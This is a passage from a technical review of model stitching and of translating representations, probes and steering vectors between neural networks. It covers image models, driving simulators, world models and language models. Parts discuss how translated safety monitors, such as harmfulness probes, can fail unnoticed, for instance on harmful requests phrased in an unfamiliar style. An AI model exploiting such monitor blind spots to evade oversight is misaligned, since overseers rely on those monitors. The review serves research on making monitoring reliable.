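An abnormal vector can be harmless. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common ways of editing a network's activations often push them outside their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless divergences, which don't affect the network's behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways and bring out dormant behaviour. In the cat and dog example, a change in b₂ is pernicious because the later layers give that coordinate a weight of 5, but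 it would be harmless if the weight were 0. Task-loss matching favours pernicious changes because only they lower the loss.

### What a failed stitch shows

High accuracy after task-loss matching is therefore weak evidence that two representations are similar. Low accuracy is better evidence that they differ, because task-loss matching searches all linear maps, including those that would produce normal vectors. If even the best map does badly, no linear map can produce vectors that B's later layers can use. Balogh and Jelasity accept the method for showing that representations differ.

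The argument depends on having found the best map. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, object that a failed stitch may only mean that training didn't find a good one. Mai and colleagues found such a case when they joined two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, after the second of 24 layers. The stitching layer reached 25.1 percent accuracy on satellite images when trained on the task loss from a random start, and 51.7 percent when first trained to match the receiver's final features. Anyone using a failed stitch as evidence should therefore try several starting points first.

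### Stitching colours, birdsong and noise

Smith and colleagues mainly argue against the other inference, that a successful stitch shows the networks share information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one ResNet-18 to name the digit when the colours were random, so that it had to rely on shape. They trained another to name the colour and ignore the digit. Then they joined the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. With the join before the first residual block, the stitched network scored 99.9 percent, compared with 97.8 percent for the intact digit network. It also beat the intact network at the other four joins.

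The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a source network on plain coloured patches and joined it to a network trained on greyscale digits. They also trained and tested the stitch on plain patches, with each colour standing for a digit. Accuracy was 100 percent at every join, although none of the patches contained a digit. An untrained source network did equally well, as did artificial representations made of one random vector per class plus a little noise.

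They repeated the exercise with ResNet-50s, each trained on one of three datasets. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. Stylized ImageNet contains those photographs repainted so that local texture no longer indicates the class. The third dataset consists of birdsong spectrograms, which the network classifies into ten species. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Source → receiver | Join before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final layer | Intact receiver |
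|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

Stitching therefore does not always work. The Stylized network never came close to the ImageNet receiver's accuracy, and photographs matched the birdsong receiver only when stitched in immediately before its final layer. Random noise, however, did better than either.

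Smith and colleagues think the explanation is clustering. A good classifier gathers the inputs of each class into a tight cluster. An affine stitch can send ten points to any ten targets, provided the points don't all fit in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. The stitch only has to send each cluster to a place where B's later layers give the desired label, regardless of why its inputs cluster together. As expected under this explanation, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent when they doubled the radius of the noise clusters for a digit network.

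They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so the correct output for an image of a 7 was "8". In the later layers, this stitching worked as well as it did with unshifted labels. A stitch can therefore reach full accuracy while translating every concept into the wrong one.

These stitches were trained and tested on images where the cues agreed or where only one was present. The effect of conflicting cues wasn't measured, but it can be inferred from the set-up. If a 7 appears on a red background, the colour paired with 0, the digit network outputs 7, while the stitched network outputs 0 if the stitch relays only colour. In that case, the two would agree on about one image in ten with random backgrounds, compared with nearly all of the matched images. For the network trained on plain patches, accuracy at classifying colour also fell to 68.6 percent when digits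 appeared on the backgrounds, even before any translation.

A harmfulness probe could fail in the same way. If it relies partly on the writing style of its training data, as Cao and colleagues' probes seem to, a map fitted with labels from that data could connect A's feature for style to B's feature for harm. The error would go unnoticed until a harmful request arrived in a different style.

### Matching in both directions

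In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) first tried to solve the problem by changing what the map has to match. Their objective, which needs no labels, compares the stitched network with B at the join and at every later layer except the output. To test it, they joined networks trained on clean pictures, but fitted the stitch on pictures with a small added marker that gave away the class. Stitches fitted by task-loss matching learned to use the marker, though neither network had, and lost accuracy on clean pictures. Stitches fitted by matching representations kept their accuracy on clean pictures, but they also used the marker in some pairs of networks trained on different tasks.

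They found something similar with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.5 percent of clean images correctly but no attacked ones, while a robust one classified 85.5 percent of clean images and 40.7 percent of attacked ones correctly. When they joined two ordinary networks and trained the stitch to reduce task loss on attacked images, the stitched network had robustness that neither original had, but it was less accurate on clean images.

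Athanasiadis and colleagues found that late layers could stand in for early ones even under their own label-free objective, though early layers could not stand in for late ones. They conclude that the high similarity between distant layers is at least partly real, and on this point they disagree with Balogh and Jelasity, who treat it as an artefact of training on labels.

Their answer to Smith and colleagues came in 2026, with *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Ordinary stitching tests forward compatibility, which means that B's later layers can work with A's representations. The 2026 paper adds backward compatibility: inputs that A represents alike should also be alike for B. To test this, it uses identically represented inputs. For an image x, these are images x′ with

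‖h_A(x′) − h_A(x)‖ / ‖h_A(x)‖ ≤ ρ

for a small tolerance ρ. The method makes one for each training image by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels for 200 steps to shrink this ratio. It then fits the stitching layer on the new images, using B's response to x′ as the target, and compares the stitched network with B on ordinary test images.

The coloured digits show why this helps. Let A be the colour network and x a 7 on a red background. A suitable x′ might be a red, noisy image with no digit. A gives both images nearly the same vector, but B doesn't. The map learns to send A's vector for red images to B's vector for red noise, so on the real 7 the stitched network no longer agrees with B. If A relied on shape, x′ would have to preserve the shape features A uses, and B would be more likely to recognise them.

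Agreement between the two networks' probability vectors, p and q, is p·q / max(p·p, q·q). It is 1 when the vectors are identical and 0 when the networks put all their probability on different classes. For networks that rely on different cues, most ordinary stitching methods gave an agreement roughly between the values for the two intact networks, while invariance-aware stitching gave much sharper drops in agreement. Direct matching on ordinary images often detected the difference too, but it showed high similarity again in deeper layers, or at the last layer in transformers, which matters for monitors that read deep layers.

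The new method found ordinary and adversarially trained networks less similar to each other than standard stitching suggested, and pairs of adversarially trained networks the most similar. Fitting on the new images with the original class labels still let the stitch exploit shortcuts, because those labels contain no information about B's response.

The method isn't fully reliable. When the target was B's output probabilities, it failed to find the identity map for a larger transformer joined to itself. Its scores are also hard to interpret, because the x′ images start as noise and may look like nothing in the real world. Two networks could use the same cues on every real photograph and still respond differently to such images, which may partly explain why robust pairs come out as most similar. A low score is therefore a warning about unusual or adversarial inputs, but it doesn't prove that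 the networks differ on ordinary ones.

### How to train the stitching layer

Mai and colleagues' work on large vision models is the best evidence on how to fit a map between networks trained very differently. The table shows accuracy on satellite images for DINOv2 stitched to SigLIP2. All three stitches end with training on the task loss and differ only in how they start.

| Starting point | Join after layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
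|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1% | 39.4% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Direct matching at the join | 33.1% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Matching the final features | 51.7% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

Matching the final features first worked best at all of these joins, with the largest advantage in early layers. As a control, Mai and colleagues inserted the same trainable layer into SigLIP2 alone. The control reached 50.5 percent accuracy at layer 6, compared with 59.8 percent for the stitched pair. The extra accuracy is useful for building a classifier but is a warning for translating concepts because, as they point out, a layer that reproduced SigLIP2's features perfectly would only equal the control. The gain must come from vectors that differ from the ones SigLIP2 would compute.

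Mai and colleagues suggest that starting from matched final features reduces the risk of abnormal vectors. Balogh and Jelasity's results cast some doubt on this, since their maps also began with direct matching and then drifted during task training. The evidence is stronger for the matching stage alone, which kept the distance at the join about as low as direct matching did, so it seems safer to leave out task training when building a translation.

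That stage needs no labels, and in one test it didn't need images from the task either. Mai and colleagues fitted the layer on 1.1 million general images, then trained a linear classifier on the stitched features. With DINOv2 as the source, accuracy on satellite images was 53.8 percent, compared with 54.7 percent when they fitted the layer on satellite images. The new classifier may have compensated for some of the layer's errors, which a frozen probe couldn't do.

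Their standard stitching layer is a small nonlinear network. A linear one reached only 26.1 percent when they joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 2, but from layer 10 on it came within about three percentage points of the nonlinear one.

### Checking translated states against normal ones

Before using a stitched network or a translated steering vector, one should compare the vectors it gives B with the vectors B computes itself. A simple measure needs only the mean μ and covariance Σ of B's representations on ordinary inputs. For a translated vector z, it is

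d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The average of d² over B's own vectors equals the number of coordinates. For example, if those vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01, the average is 2. The vector (0, 1) then has an ordinary length but a d² of 100. If there are fewer inputs than coordinates, Σ has no inverse and needs a ridge-style correction.

Unusually low values are also a bad sign. The ridge map in the earlier two-feature example shrank the rare feature to a fifth of its size, which makes translated vectors look more typical than real ones. Running the same check on B stitched to itself by the same fitting method is a useful baseline, because it shows how much deviation the method causes on its own.

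Researchers have begun to develop finer tests for language models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) maps how strongly the space around an activation expands, and finds that English, Chinese and Greek text each occupy a separate region of low expansion. Its steering method adjusts the steering strength for each input so that the steered activation lands inside such a region. The same map could show whether a translated steering vector pushes B's activations into a region they don't normally occupy.

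*Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to report when someone had added a steering vector to their activations. The models detected up to 95.5 percent of vectors for concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. But how well they detected new types of vector depended closely on how similar those vectors were to the training direction. A detector trained on one kind of abnormal state may therefore miss another, so anyone using one to check a translation map should test it on vectors from that map.

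A translation could pass all these checks and still be wrong. The stitch that turned each 7 into an 8 could do so by producing normal vectors for an 8. The test therefore also has to compare T(h_A(x)) with h_B(x) on the same input, and B's probe should classify both vectors the same way. Some inputs should break the usual pairing of cues, such as a 7 on a red background or a harmful request in a harmless style.

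## How does zero-shot stitching hold up when the domain changes?

Most of the stitches that drove a receiving network into abnormal states were trained on labels. Zero-shot stitching skips that training. It computes the translation from anchors alone and leaves the joined parts of the networks unchanged, so it can't learn to produce odd vectors that happen to give the right answer. But it depends entirely on the anchors, which may represent inputs from a new domain poorly.

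### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoid fitting a map at all. They replace each representation with a list of its similarities to k anchors a₁, …, a_k:

r_A(x) = (cos(h_A(x), h_A(a₁)), …, cos(h_A(x), h_A(a_k)))

Here cos(u, v) = uᵀv/(‖u‖‖v‖) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose B's space is a rotated or reflected copy of A's, enlarged by a factor c, so that h_B(x) = cR h_A(x) with RᵀR = I. Then the numerator and denominator of each cosine both grow by a factor of c², so the list is the same in both networks.

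For example, suppose two anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in network A, and an input lies at (0.6, 0.8). Network B rotates everything by a quarter turn and doubles its scale, which puts the anchors at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the input at (−1.6, 1.2). The input's coordinates have changed, but its cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8 in both networks, so a classifier trained on the similarities from A can also use those from B.

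This fails if B also adds an offset, such as (3, 0), to every vector. The anchors then move to (3, 2) and (1, 0) and the input to (1.4, 1.2), which changes the input's list of cosine similarities to (0.99, 0.76). Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside common networks to keep representations centred.

The method, which Bakker and Louizos later used for their safety probes, also requires training the later layers or the classifier on similarity lists from the start. This lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, networks trained this way reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 66.7, compared with 68.9 for ordinary networks.

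### Translating into the receiver's own coordinates

Reusing an existing classifier requires vectors in its coordinates. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) fit a map directly on pairs of anchors. They first standardise each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, using statistics from the anchors only, and pad the smaller space with zeros if the sizes differ. Then they fit an affine map, a linear map without an offset, or an orthogonal Procrustes map, and undo the standardisation on B's side.

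Inverse relative projection combines the two ideas. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, compute the similarity list in A and then ask which vector in B would have the same list. Let the rows of K_A and K_B be the centred, unit-length anchors in each network, and let x and y be an input's unit-length vectors. If K_A x = K_B y, then

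y = K_B⁺ K_A x

where K_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse even when the matrix isn't square. In the example without the offset, K_A is the identity and K_B has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Solving for the list (0.6, 0.8) gives y = (−0.8, 0.6). That is the right direction, but the length is 1 instead of 2, because a list of angles contains no lengths.

Nobody needs access to both networks at once, because one party can publish similarity lists from A and another can decode them with B's anchors. But decoding is unstable when anchors are alike. If two anchors in a plane are six degrees apart, an error of 0.01 in one similarity becomes an error of about 0.1 in the decoded vector. Maiorca and colleagues therefore prune anchors that point in nearly the same direction and average the results from several pruned sets.

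They justify ignoring lengths by noting that multiplying a classifier's input by a positive constant mostly makes its answer more or less confident and leaves the top class unchanged. But a monitor compares a score with a fixed threshold, so the same scaling can change its result. Even the ranking of inputs can change if each vector is scaled separately. An input with score 0.9 and length 3 ranks above one with score 0.5 and length 1, but after both vectors are scaled to unit length, the scores are 0.3 and 0.5.

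| Method | Assumption about the two spaces | Requirement on the receiving side |
|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | Inputs make the same angles with the anchors in both, after centring | Later layers that trained on similarity lists |
| Semantic alignment, Procrustes | One rotation or reflection relates them after standardisation | None, unless the method discards lengths |
| Semantic alignment, affine | One matrix and one offset relate them everywhere | None, unless the method discards lengths |
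| Inverse relative projection | Same angles, and anchors that span B's space | Verdicts that don't depend on vector length |

In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) divides such methods into those that map each network separately into a common space and those that link two networks directly. Both need anchors that correspond across the networks.

### How a new domain breaks the assumptions

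A new domain does not by itself make the similarity lists disagree. If one rotation, one scale and one offset relate A and B on every possible input, and both networks subtract the mean of the same anchors, the lists agree even on inputs that look nothing like the anchors. However, the lists can agree on these inputs and no longer be useful.

Suppose the anchors lie along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space. Two ordinary inputs at (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0) have the similarity lists (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Inputs from the new domain have a large component along the third axis, such as (0.1, 0.05, 1) and (0.05, 0.1, 1), and their lists are (0.10, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.10). These two inputs differ by only 0.05 in each similarity, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary pair, so a mismatch between the networks that was harmless before can now swap them. Worse, (0.1, 0.05, −1) has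 the same list as (0.1, 0.05, 1), although the two point in nearly opposite directions.

Changed means cause errors when the two networks are centred on different data, for instance A on last year's English requests and B on this year's Turkish ones. The translation then gains an offset like the one in the first example. Standardisation can also distort coordinates that barely vary among the anchors. Suppose such a coordinate is identical in both networks apart from noise, but its estimated standard deviation is 0.02 in A and 0.04 in B. The translation will double that coordinate on every new input, including inputs where it is large.

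The assumption of a single rotation may also be false. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, tested it on text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. They measured the distances between many pairs of texts in two models. The two models' distances were strongly correlated for nearby texts (above 0.8 on one dataset), but the correlation fell towards zero for distant texts. This means that the same texts were neighbours in both models, but the neighbourhoods were arranged differently.

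Their explanation applies to contrastive training, which pulls variants of the same text together and spreads different texts apart. Let the matrix G describe how a model stretches small displacements around a text. To leading order, training minimises

c·tr(G) − (λ/2) log det G

where c measures how far the variants spread and λ how strongly training pushes texts apart. Setting the derivative to zero gives G = (λ/2c)I. The model then stretches all directions around the text equally, by a factor of √(λ/2c), and the ratio between small distances in two models is √(λ₁/λ₂). The argument assumes that variants spread equally in every direction, and its error grows with the square of the distance. If the spread varies from region to region, the ratio can vary too. Chen, Cao and colleagues found a much weaker pattern in models without contrastive training, so one shouldn't assume that it holds inside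 a chat model.

Where it holds, each neighbourhood of A matches its counterpart in B up to a rotation and a scale, but different neighbourhoods may need different rotations. A map fitted on Wikipedia and accurate there could therefore be wrong for clinical notes, even without noise.

### New data of the same kind

Most published successes come from an easier test, in which the anchors and the test inputs belong to the same dataset. Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on one language model's similarity lists and tested them on another's. F1 fell from 88.1 to 75.9 for classifying questions by type, and from 97.4 to 80.5 for encyclopedia entries, though the latter result varied by 21 points between runs. When they used raw coordinates instead of similarity lists, F1 after the swap was 21.5 for the questions and 7.0 for the entries.

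Swapping encoders lowered scores more when the classes were finer. For photographs in CIFAR-100's 20 coarse categories, a classifier built on one vision transformer scored 91.9 with its own encoder and 76.8 to 84.3 with three others. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the same kind of swap cut the score from 78.9 to between 30.8 and 48.3. The CIFAR-100 test gives little evidence of how a translation performs in a new domain, because the classifiers had trained on that dataset, although Moschella and colleagues point out that the encoders had not.

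Direct maps do better when there are many anchors. In the 2023 tests, Maiorca and colleagues used about as many anchors as the space has dimensions. They averaged scores over many pairs of encoder and classifier, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Dataset | Own encoder | Raw coordinates | Similarity lists | Linear map | Affine map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
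| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Question types | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The Procrustes map matches or beats the more flexible linear one throughout, which supports the view that the spaces differ mainly by a rotation, at least within one dataset. When Maiorca and colleagues scaled vectors to unit length instead of standardising them, the linear map's score on handwritten digits dropped from 0.89 to 0.61, while the Procrustes map's barely changed (0.91 against 0.90). A linear map this sensitive to normalisation on familiar data may well do worse in a new domain, where means and norms change.

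### Another language and foreign anchors

Moschella and colleagues tested something closer to a real domain shift using product reviews. They trained a classifier on English reviews to tell good ratings from bad, then attached encoders trained on Spanish, French or Japanese. The anchors were either English reviews with machine translations or parallel sentences from Wikipedia, which are mostly unrelated to product reviews. The table shows F1 scores.

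| Encoder's language | Raw coordinates | Anchors from translated reviews | Anchors from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Taking the anchors from Wikipedia lowered scores by 4 points in Spanish and 8 in French, but did not lower them in Japanese. Changing the language lowered scores much more, by up to 24 points in Japanese. Moschella and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates anchors from another domain as long as the encoder handles them properly, and the Spanish result supports this. However, the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, so guessing scores about 50, and sentiment is probably one of the most prominent features of a review's representation. The CIFAR and ImageNet results suggest that scores would fall further for subtler concepts.

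Chen, Cao and colleagues report even better results with foreign anchors, but their method doesn't keep relying on them. The task is to find which vectors in two collections belong to the same text when about 30 percent of the texts appear in both. Their method, geometric embedding hashing, starts from a few known pairs and works in rounds:

1. It draws many small sets of anchors and describes each vector by its distances to them, giving distant anchors little weight.
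2. For each set, it proposes matches between vectors that are each other's nearest neighbours under this description.
3. It counts how many sets support each match and promotes the best-supported ones to new anchors.

With 30 starting pairs from a different dataset, precision was between 77 and 87 percent and recall mostly between 80 and 97 percent. The later rounds make this possible. In a separate test, with 15 starting pairs from the right dataset, precision and recall both fell to about 2 percent when Chen, Cao and colleagues stopped after the first round. Anchors from another dataset only have to be good enough to find a few from the right one. This works for a company that can run a collection of new texts through both networks, though the company could simply use those texts as anchors. The method doesn't help with a single unusual request that has no similar texts around it.

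### Unfamiliar inputs, mixed sources and chains

In *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation* (ICML 2026), Yang and Cao tested translation on a larger scale, using all 90 ordered pairs of 10 embedding models and 6 datasets. They criticised the usual practice of testing one pair at a time on data like the training data, and added three harder conditions: unfamiliar inputs, databases that mix vectors from several models, and chains in which the output of one translation is the input to the next.

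Mixing translated and native documents hurts ranking because translation errors aren't spread evenly. If a translated document vector has an error e that is unrelated to the query, its squared distance from the query grows by about ‖e‖². If ‖e‖² is 0.10, a relevant document from a model whose vectors translate badly can move from a squared distance of 0.50 to 0.60 and rank behind less relevant native documents at 0.55.

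Chaining adds errors and can amplify them. Let T₁ translate from A to B and T₂ from B to C. The final error is

T₂T₁h_A − h_C = T₂(T₁h_A − h_B) + (T₂h_B − h_C)

so its length is at most ‖T₂‖ times the first error plus the second, where ‖T₂‖ is the most that T₂ can stretch a vector. With errors of 0.1 in each step and a stretch of 2, the chain can be off by 0.3. The first error may also point in a direction that T₂'s anchors never covered, which is where a fitted map is least reliable.

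Yang and Cao derive a geometric error bound that accounts for the amplification in all three conditions, and they use the same analysis to build a confidence score. The score is useful because existing translators don't indicate whether the vector they return is any good. Yang and Cao's own translator is a hierarchical mixture of experts, which combines or selects specialised components according to the input. These components adapt locally with few extra parameters, which fits the evidence that neighbourhoods need different maps. Yang, Cao and Ren had earlier started from the same idea of local agreement in *Integrating vector databases across embedding models* (2026), where they fitted a separate rotation for each cluster of anchors.

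Recall@100 is the share of correct results that a search returns among its first hundred. Mixing and chaining reduced it by 7.2 to 92.3 percent for existing methods and by 0.5 to 2.6 percent for the mixture of experts. On unfamiliar inputs, the mixture beat every baseline for every pair of models and every dataset. These are strong results for search, but Recall@100 doesn't drop when a correct document slips from first place to ninetieth. A similar error in a monitor's input could change the monitor's verdict.

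### When the average similarity hides the failure

Vec2vec, a translator that needs no paired anchors, shows the clearest failure on unfamiliar text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained it on search queries and Wikipedia passages, using a separate set of texts for each model. It maps both models' vectors into a common space. They trained it to make translated vectors indistinguishable from real ones, to preserve the similarities between texts, and to return vectors to their starting point after a round trip. They then tested the same translators on tweets and clinical notes.

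Each cell in the table gives two reported measures. The first is the average cosine between a translated vector and the receiving model's own vector for the same text. The second is top-1 accuracy, the share of translated vectors that lie closer to the correct vector than to any other candidate. The model names are short labels for public embedding models.

| Translation | Text like the training text | Tweets | Clinical notes |
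|---|---|---|---|
| gtr → e5 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.01 |
| granite → gte | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.08 |
| stella → gtr | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.56 |
| gte → stella | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 |

For the translation from gtr to e5, the cosine was almost the same on clinical notes as on familiar text, but top-1 accuracy fell from 84 percent to 1 percent. The correct note ranked 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,096th for random order, so the translation still contained some information, but far too little to identify a note. All 16 translations from gtr, granite, gte and stella had a top-1 accuracy of at least 84 percent on familiar text, but eight of them fell below 15 percent on clinical notes. Accuracy fell much less on tweets.

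A baseline in the same tests shows that a high cosine is weak evidence of an accurate translation here. Jha and colleagues also matched the two models' vectors with optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points to minimise the total mismatch. For gtr and e5 on familiar text, this method also reached a cosine of 0.83, yet it identified essentially none of the texts and ranked the correct one 3,888th, close to random. Even a wrong text is evidently quite similar to the right one in e5's space. Clinical notes also resemble one another, so a translation can land among the notes but lose what distinguishes one patient from another. A translated probe might then still detect "medical text" but miss "dangerous dose".

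The perfect scores for gte and stella aren't strong evidence for the translator either. On familiar text, every gte vector matched the correct stella vector without any translation, so the two models' coordinates were already compatible.

### Stitched driving policies

All of these tests judge one input at a time. A network that controls a car also influences its next input. If a bad translation makes the car steer a little too far left, the next camera image comes from a slightly wrong position, which the anchors may not cover. A simple model of this is

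e_{t+1} = ρe_t + ε

where e_t is the car's deviation at step t, ε is the new error from the translation, and ρ shows whether the driving policy corrects deviations (below 1) or enlarges them (above 1). With a new error of one centimetre per step, the deviation levels off at 20 centimetres if ρ is 0.95, but it reaches 26 metres after a hundred steps if ρ is 1.05. The same average error per image can therefore be trivial or fatal.

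In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested zero-shot stitching under domain changes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They replaced the perception network, which turns camera and laser data into a representation, and kept the driving policy frozen. The car had to turn right without traffic lights and merge into dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The unchanged system scored 98.6.

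| New perception network | No stitch | Linear stitch | Convolutional stitch | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, new random start | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Different cameras and positions | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Trained on real streets | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 | 35.1 |

The linear stitch, fitted by least squares on 2,048 pairs, is zero-shot in the sense used here. It recovered almost all of the lost performance for a network with a new random initialization, about a third after a change of sensors, and practically none for the network trained on real streets.

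Scores on single images did not predict how well the car drove. Li, Xiao and colleagues also measured how well the stitched network drew a map of the scene, using the overlap between drawn and true areas. With the linear stitch, overlap was 0.31 after the change of sensors and 0.39 for the network from real streets, yet the car drove worse in the second case. The linear stitch more than doubled that network's overlap, from 0.18 without any stitch, but raised its driving score by less than one point.

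The convolutional stitch's impressive result is more likely due to its training on labelled data from CARLA, the domain of the test, than to the more expressive mapping that Li, Xiao and colleagues credit. The stitch is a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation, which in use is only an affine map applied at each position of the feature map. The network trained on real streets, with its own decoder, drew CARLA scenes with an overlap of 0.18. The stitch raised this to 0.50, so besides translating between networks, it must also have adapted the network's perception to the simulator. Like other stitches trained on task loss, it could have done so partly by producing vectors that the original perception network never would.

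The experiment therefore shows that a stitch fitted in the new domain can restore driving there. It does not test whether an old stitch keeps working when the domain changes, which would require fitting the stitch in dry weather, freezing it, and driving in snow. All the driving scores also come from a single type of traffic situation.

### Stitched world models

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action. A planner can use it to compare possible actions before taking any. Errors also compound within the model's predictions, because its output for one step becomes its input for the next.

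In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with the same architecture on top of different frozen image encoders, in five simulated environments that included mazes, block pushing and rope handling. They then stitched pairs of these predictors together and measured how often the planner still reached its goal. For several pairs of capable models, stitching lowered the success rate by only a limited amount.

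Li, Ma and colleagues trained these stitches, which are small nonlinear networks, so they aren't zero-shot. The models in each pair had also learned the same environment, so the result is evidence of compatible predictions within a domain. Even within a domain, the architecture limited compatibility. Predictors built on three families of vision transformers grew more alike during training, as measured by shared nearest neighbours, but the one built on a ResNet remained dissimilar. It also planned poorly, succeeding in 26 percent of block-pushing trials before any stitching, compared with 68 to 90 percent for the others. But similarity and planning skill did not always go together, so a geometric comparison can't replace the planning test.

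Planning is also more sensitive to translation errors than driving along a fixed route is. The planner picks the actions with the best predicted outcome, and among thousands of candidates, some will look good only because the stitched model mispredicts them. Average prediction error on recorded trajectories will understate this problem because those trajectories were not chosen for their predicted outcomes.

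## Do probes and steering vectors moved between language models work on new kinds of input?

A monitor needs only one number per input and steering needs only one direction, so both might work with a map that is too inaccurate for a stitched driving policy, which needs a usable representation at every step. Monitoring and steering use the map differently, though, and its errors affect them differently.

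### Why a probe and a steering vector travel differently

As described earlier, a steering vector goes through the forward map and a probe through the transpose of the reverse map. The reason is that a correct translation has to preserve wᵀv, the amount by which a displacement v raises the probe's score, since this number doesn't depend on how either network lays out its coordinates. If B's representation is exactly M h_A(x), with M invertible, the only readout r for which rᵀMv = wᵀv holds for every v is

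r = (M⁻¹)ᵀw

Forward and reverse maps fitted to real data aren't exact inverses. With least squares, the reverse map M′ gives the best linear prediction of each of A's coordinates from B's vector. M′ᵀw is therefore the readout in B that best predicts A's score on the anchors, and translating a probe this way amounts to training a probe on B with A's scores as labels. Alpman and Altun also tried this directly, with a separate ridge regression for each probe. With SQuAD anchors, the regressions' AUROC was 0.034 lower than a Procrustes map's, but with unlabelled anchors from the test domains the two methods tied.

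Based on the anchors, the forward map predicts how B's vector tends to change when A's changes by v. B's later layers then process the result and may respond to an error in any coordinate, whereas a probe combines all the errors into one score. We should therefore expect an imperfect map to harm steering more than probing.

### Steering loses more than probing

Sadeghi and Becker tested translated probes and steering vectors for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in all six directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In each of the twelve cases, they compared the translated probe and the translated mean-difference steering vector with the receiving model's own. They set the strength of each steering vector so that it disturbed the receiving model's next-word predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The translated probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the native probes'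 above-chance performance, and the translated steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the native vectors' effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe.

According to Sadeghi and Becker's controls, each kind of direction transfers well only under its own law. But the difference between probing and steering is only a tendency. The researchers decided in advance to count a share of at least 80 percent as strong and one below 50 percent as weak. By this standard, only one case showed strong probing with weak steering. Both uses transferred strongly in two cases, and the other nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds.

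AUROC also understates the translated probes' losses, because near 1 it falls only slightly even when the classes become much less separated. If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the translated one keeps 88 percent of the above-chance part, the translated probe scores 0.91. For normally distributed scores, that drop means the distance between the classes has shrunk by more than a quarter. Measured by this distance, the translated probes kept 65 to 79 percent of the native probes' separation, which was still more than steering kept in nine of the twelve cases.

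Part of the steering loss may come from the map. It explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on neutral text similar to its anchors, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. However, the probes were moved with equally poor maps. In preliminary experiments, Alpman and Altun also tried writing translated states or weights back into a running model. This failed the criteria they had set in advance, so they limited their study to monitoring.

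Chen and colleagues came closest to testing steering on new kinds of input. They trained affine maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on general web text, and used European Parliament proceedings to compute steering vectors that control the language of a reply. Then they steered the models on 163 instruction prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. The translated vectors worked on average, but the languages split into two groups, one where the vectors did about as well as native ones and one where they had almost no effect. The vectors worked better for more common languages, as one would expect from maps fitted on web text, which contains little evidence about rare languages. Vectors for following general formatting instructions transferred less well.

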